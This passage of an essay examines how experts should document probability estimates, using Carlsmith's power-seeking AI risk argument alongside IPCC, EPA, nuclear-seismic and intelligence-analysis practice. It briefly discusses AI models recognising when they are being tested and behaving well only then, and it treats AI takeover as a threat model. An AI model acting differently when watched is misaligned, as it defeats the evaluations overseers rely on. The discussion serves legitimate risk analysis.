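However, a reader can't multiply a rating like "limited evidence, low agreement" by the probabilities of the other premises, so without a number for the third premise, Carlsmith's argument has no final estimate. Nobody could have found out that Aschenbrenner agrees with him about alignment but disagrees about what follows. Carlsmith similarly argues that numbers communicate his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Officials who have to set a safety budget will also act on some probability, whether or not experts supply one.

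For an argument with several steps, the second case is stronger if the number stays with its record. The IPCC rule makes more sense for a one-line finding in a summary, which people will quote alone. An author could also combine the two by writing "40% (reviewers: 0.1–80%; limited evidence, low agreement)", which would make it harder to mistake the 40% for a measurement.

Carlsmith follows two other pieces of IPCC advice. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to assess a conditional finding separately from the finding it depends on, and he does this with each premise. They also suggest stating a risk both ways, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. Carlsmith's appendix restates the premises as reasons why humanity will be fine and gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

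### What the date changes

All of Carlsmith's original evidence is from April 2021 or earlier. The AI results in mathematics mentioned earlier, from the 2025 Olympiad gold to the hundreds of new results in 2026, bear directly on the first premise, since Carlsmith lists scientific research as one of the tasks under advanced capability. They are a good reason to raise the 65%, though they don't prove that developers can build a full APS system, which also needs planning and strategic awareness.

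Updating the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, changes some estimates much more than others. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but Wallace's figure was low mainly because he gave that premise only a 10% chance. Raising it to 95% and leaving the other premises unchanged brings Wallace's estimate to 16% and the engineer's to only 2.4%. The engineer was optimistic because they expected early failures to prompt corrections in time, and mathematical results provide little evidence about that. A reader who had only the two overall figures could not tell that the updated estimates would differ by a factor of about seven.

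The same results also affect the third premise, though less directly. Carlsmith expects full protection against power-seeking to be very difficult, but notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress. A reader who now expects APS systems by 2030 should give that point much less weight and raise the 40% estimate.

Earlier arrival would also make today's experiments more informative, because the systems researchers can test would be closer to the ones that matter. The proxy score of 1 therefore applies to the 2021 evidence, and a scorer working from tests of 2026 models might give a 2 or 3. Those tests would also have to address whether a model can tell that it is being tested, because if it can, its good behaviour is weaker evidence about how it will behave afterwards. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition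 that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

### Does splitting a claim lower the answer?

Several reviewers objected that a chain of premises biases the result downwards, a problem the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and multiplying the premises together compounds the error. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but an author who gives each one 80% will get 26%.

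People may also estimate the probability of a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance, but the second rises to 80% if the first is true. The chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, but someone who forgets that the premises are connected will calculate 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

Nate Soares, another reviewer, criticised the structure of the argument. Carlsmith's premises describe a series of things that must all go wrong, while Soares thinks humanity needs a series of things to go right. Suppose three independent safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.8% if all three must fail, but 49% if one failure is enough. Soares merged the later premises and arrived at more than 77%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland similarly suspects that asking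 how to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how to reach lasting safety, leads to estimates that are too low.

Some of the reviewers' numbers fit the objection. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly to correct for this bias. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel writes that he was surprised that his probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall forecast was 1%, although the two can differ without any bias.

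These gaps show that the two methods disagree, but not which one is right. Carlsmith accepts that the bias is possible, but replies in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that estimating a claim without dividing it into steps can hide how many things must happen for it to come true. Someone who estimates the risk directly at 10% may never have considered whether people would correct the systems after the first trillion dollars of damage.

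Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He was already used to thinking in terms of the original six, and he doubts that the exercise removed much bias. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to the three-premise or six-premise version and compare their answers. In the meantime, authors can publish a direct estimate beside the product, as Kokotajlo did, and explain any gap.

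## What documentation costs and what it distorts

A survey respondent can give a probability of human extinction in a minute or two, but an elicitation with a full record can take several years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) estimates that such an elicitation costs $200,000 to $2 million. Before any expert states a probability, the paper allows two months to define the problem, two to six to break it into questions, two to identify the expertise needed, three to five to hire a contractor, and two to five to find and vet the experts. These steps would take 11 to 20 months if done one after another, though some can overlap.

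The Swiss nuclear industry has paid for two earthquake studies at the highest SSHAC level, covering the same four sites. Studer's *Site Amplification Studies for NPP Sites in Switzerland within the Project PEGASOS* reports that the first ran from 2001 to 2004 and involved 21 international experts. It left wide uncertainty, so the operators commissioned a second, which ran from 2008 to 2013. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) lists 25 key experts from nine countries, a main report of more than 3,000 pages, 490 presentations, 435 technical notes and 90 technical reports for the second study. The main report alone would take more than 100 hours to read at two minutes a page.

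The second study roughly halved the uncertainty about rare, high-frequency shaking at the surface: the high estimate was about 3 times the low one, down from about 6 times. But different kinds of new soil measurements gave inconsistent results, which increased the uncertainty about how the ground under the plants would respond to the rarest earthquakes.

The regulator's review team then rejected the results for safety use, despite five years of documented work. The record did let the reviewers say exactly where they disagreed. In its reply, swissnuclear (2015), the operators' umbrella organisation, lists the team's six objections to the part about earthquake sources, including how the experts had set the largest possible earthquake and used the earthquake catalogue. The regulator, ENSI, reported that its examination had taken considerably longer than expected.

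Sharing a study makes it cheaper for each user. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* describes a four-year project by three organisations whose earthquake-source model serves the whole central and eastern United States. A contract document for NRC's *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities* shows that the regulator had by then committed $731,845, which was only part of the total cost. Each plant can add a smaller local study instead of starting again.

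Food safety studies also take a lot of expert time. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease in which 72 experts sat on 134 panels. The panels averaged 13 members, so each expert sat on an average of about 24. Members of the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) standing panels spend ten to twenty working days a year in plenary meetings and should expect to prepare for about as long as each meeting lasts, according to EFSA's *External experts*.

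### Who drops out

The foodborne disease study approached 299 potential experts and ended up with 72 (24%). *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* defends this rate on the grounds that test questions measure how well the remaining experts judge uncertainty, so it matters less who declined. This answers doubts about accuracy well, but test questions cannot reveal whether a missing expert knew of a danger that nobody on the panel had considered.

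A lighter task does not guarantee a higher response rate. Only 15% of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey took part, though the invitations went to thousands of people, whereas the food study recruited through peer nominations.

The existential risk tournament lost a larger share of its AI experts than of its superforecasters. Hadshar reports that 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts forecast AI risk in the tournament, but only 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts answered the comparable questions in the survey afterwards, drops of about 11% and 25%. The expert group is small, and nobody tested whether workload was the cause, but specialists with demanding jobs may find it hardest to spare the time.

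In a small field, a large panel can also leave few people to review its work. EPA bars participants in an elicitation from reviewing it, so if 20 of a field's 30 specialists join the panel, only ten are left to check the result. Organisers under time pressure may choose a smaller panel. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures* reports that some health assessments have relied on a single expert because of deadlines, although the practice has a bad reputation. Practitioners cited in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommend at least six experts and see little benefit beyond 12.

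### When giving reasons makes judgments worse

Writing down reasons can also change the judgment. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked from 1st to 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the tasters' rankings, compared with 0.55 for students who gave no reasons. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated highly.

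Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then change their opinion to fit. A forecaster could likewise give too much weight to a published benchmark and too little to years of experience that are hard to describe.

The jam experiment was small, and there is no correct answer to how much a student should like a jam. A large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 failed to support a related claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after careful thought. But in 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found an effect similar to the jam experiment's in forecasting. Self-described basketball experts who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners of college tournament games than those who did not.

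In a 1980 study by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were. Writing a reason against their own answer made their confidence more realistic, while writing only a reason in favour did not. This supports rules that require written contrary evidence, such as the US intelligence standards. As with evidence dossiers, recording a quick estimate before writing the reasons would show readers whether the reasons changed the number.

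### Accountability for reasoning and for results

Documentation also makes authors answerable to readers, and the effect depends on who the readers are and when authors learn that they will have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. People thought more self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and sound reasoning and whose views they did not know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to move towards them. When they learned of the requirement only after committing themselves, they tended to defend what they had already said.

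Accountability can strengthen some biases. In the *dilution effect*, people make less extreme predictions when irrelevant details accompany useful evidence. People who have to justify their judgments can be more prone to it because they try to use all the information they have. An author who has to discuss every source may likewise let irrelevant ones weaken the estimate.

In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Some were accountable for their process, meaning how well they reasoned and explained themselves, some for the accuracy of their forecasts, some for both, and a control group for neither.

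Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. But the process group shared knowledge more effectively, which helped people who read their explanations. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and more helpful to readers than the accuracy group.

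Most documentation standards hold authors accountable only for their process. The experiment suggests that this is better than no accountability, at least when forecasters also learn how events turn out. Authors who estimate extinction risk never get that feedback, but they could publish short-term forecasts based on the same reasoning and be held accountable for their accuracy.

### Easy citations and cautious findings

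If authors must support every number with a source, they may leave out a danger that nobody can yet model. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by the 2090s. This range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the authors found no adequate basis for an estimate in the published literature. The range in effect counted these changes as zero, although the authors did not believe they would be zero.

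Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) use this case in *Climate Change Prediction* to argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a mild one because they value restraint and scepticism. In support, Brysse and colleagues note that sea level had been rising near the top of the range in earlier IPCC projections. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the IPCC's frequent use of "medium confidence" and "likely".

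The ratings are weaker evidence of excess caution, because "medium confidence" is too cautious only if the findings warranted higher confidence. Comparing projections with later measurements is a better test, but Brysse and colleagues chose cases that illustrated their thesis. The IPCC has also overstated risks, as in its 2007 statements about Himalayan glaciers and African harvests.

Defenders of the IPCC can add that the 2007 report stated the exclusion of rapid ice flow beside its sea-level range, so readers knew what was missing and could add their own allowance. An undocumented figure of 59 cm would have hidden the problem. The 2013 report included an estimate for ice flow, which is partly why its highest range reached 82 cm. The IPCC could still have done better in 2007 by adding a rough figure for ice flow and labelling it as its own judgment.

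A long record can also give a guess too much authority. EPA warns that caveats can gradually be lost until readers treat experts' judgments like measurements, and that when very little is known, numbers may look more precise than they are.

### Box-ticking

Once officials start grading records, authors may write for the graders. Bishop reports that ODNI printed tens of thousands of laminated cards listing its analytic standards for analysts to carry. Bishop also cites criticism from Josh Kerbel and Mark Lowenthal that the standards are elementary and that grading finished reports treats analysis as an outdated production line. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns of a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It also says the endnote formatting rules are almost as detailed as a publisher's style manual but give little guidance on images, which can make weak evidence look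 certain. Rigour also takes time, and a report that arrives after the decision can't inform it.

Authors could treat the eight fields of a full record as boxes to tick. Under grounds for revision, for example, an author could write "new evidence", which is true of every estimate. The pump engineer instead wrote that one more failure would raise the estimate from 10% to 12.5%, which readers can check.

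The usual reply is that the standards were never meant to guarantee good analysis. Bishop calls them necessary but insufficient, raising "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling", and cites Lowenthal and another sceptic, John Gentry, for this view. Since even critics accept that the standards improved on earlier practice, their objections are better reasons to change how the documentation is graded than to stop requiring it. Reviewers could check whether an outsider could use each entry to find a mistake, instead of whether the author filled it in.

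Editors could also apply the standards before publication. A team at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, developed a way to label each edit with the standard it serves. The team thinks this might make analysts more willing to accept the edits. Bishop presents the practice as promising but untested.

### What authors cannot publish

Some evidence would do harm if authors published it. A record could expose informants or a company's unreleased models, or describe a possible disaster in enough detail to help someone cause it.

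This last danger worried the funders of the existential risk tournament, so the organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in the survey afterwards and did not collect written reasons. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians as a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.01% chance of extinction. Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3.3% over a century, which is 330 times the superforecasters' extinction figure. Ord's definition is broader and his period about 20 years longer, but without the forecasters' reasons nobody can tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

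Authors can reduce the loss by writing a public report and a restricted annex. ODNI did something similar with its collection of good analytic practices, issuing a classified compendium in 2010 and a more widely shared version, still for official use only, in 2015. US government guidelines on information quality, which EPA summarises, normally expect independent analysts to be able to reproduce important results, but allow exceptions for confidentiality. Even when results are confidential, authors can usually publish the exact question, the method and the steps of the calculation.

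Outside reviewers with access to the annex can check the rest. They should state publicly what they saw, whether the public version describes it fairly, and whether the hidden evidence would raise or lower the estimate, though sometimes even the direction would reveal too much. Readers always have to trust the reviewers, which is more reasonable when the reviewers are free to object, as the Swiss regulator's team did.

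### How much record an estimate deserves

Several agencies already match the effort to the purpose. EFSA's *Guidance on protocol development* lets assessors choose among informal, semi-formal and formal ways of collecting expert judgment. The NRC advises sponsors to weigh a facility's importance to safety, technical uncertainty, public concern and available resources, so an ordinary building needs a much simpler earthquake study than a nuclear plant.

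EPA counts a regulation as major if its impact exceeds $100 million. By a rough calculation, a $2 million elicitation is worth its price if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing a $100 million mistake. If five agencies rely on the same estimate and would each make that mistake, the chance only needs to exceed 0.4%.

By this reasoning, the stakes of human extinction could justify almost any spending on documentation, but only if the record might change what somebody does. The money should go to the parts of an estimate that matter most. In its 2014 guidance, EFSA recommends quickly assessing every uncertain input, then running a full elicitation for only the most influential ones. Deaths from fine particles were a good subject for a multiyear expert study because avoiding them accounts for up to 90% of the monetised benefits in EPA's analyses of air rules, as *Expert Judgment Assessment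 of The Mortality Impact* explains.

These considerations support a rule with three levels:

| Use of the estimate | What the author records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A passing remark | Event, period, conditions, name and date, and "gut feeling" if that is the derivation | Nobody in advance |
| A published figure that others will cite or combine with their own | All eight fields, with most detail on the inputs that affect the result most | At least one outsider, who tries to find a mistake |
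| A basis for costly or irreversible decisions | The same, plus several experts' separate estimates and reasons, with a restricted annex if necessary | Independent reviewers, from the planning stage |

Documenting a passing remark takes only a sentence or two, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not doing it. But authors cannot always predict how others will use a number. Hubinger's short post ended up in headlines, yet it would be unreasonable to expect a 3,000-page report behind every such post. EPA warns that an elicitation designed for internal planning may be unsuitable for a regulation, even if its numbers seem to fit. An official who wants to base a safety budget on a passing remark should therefore commission the fuller record first.
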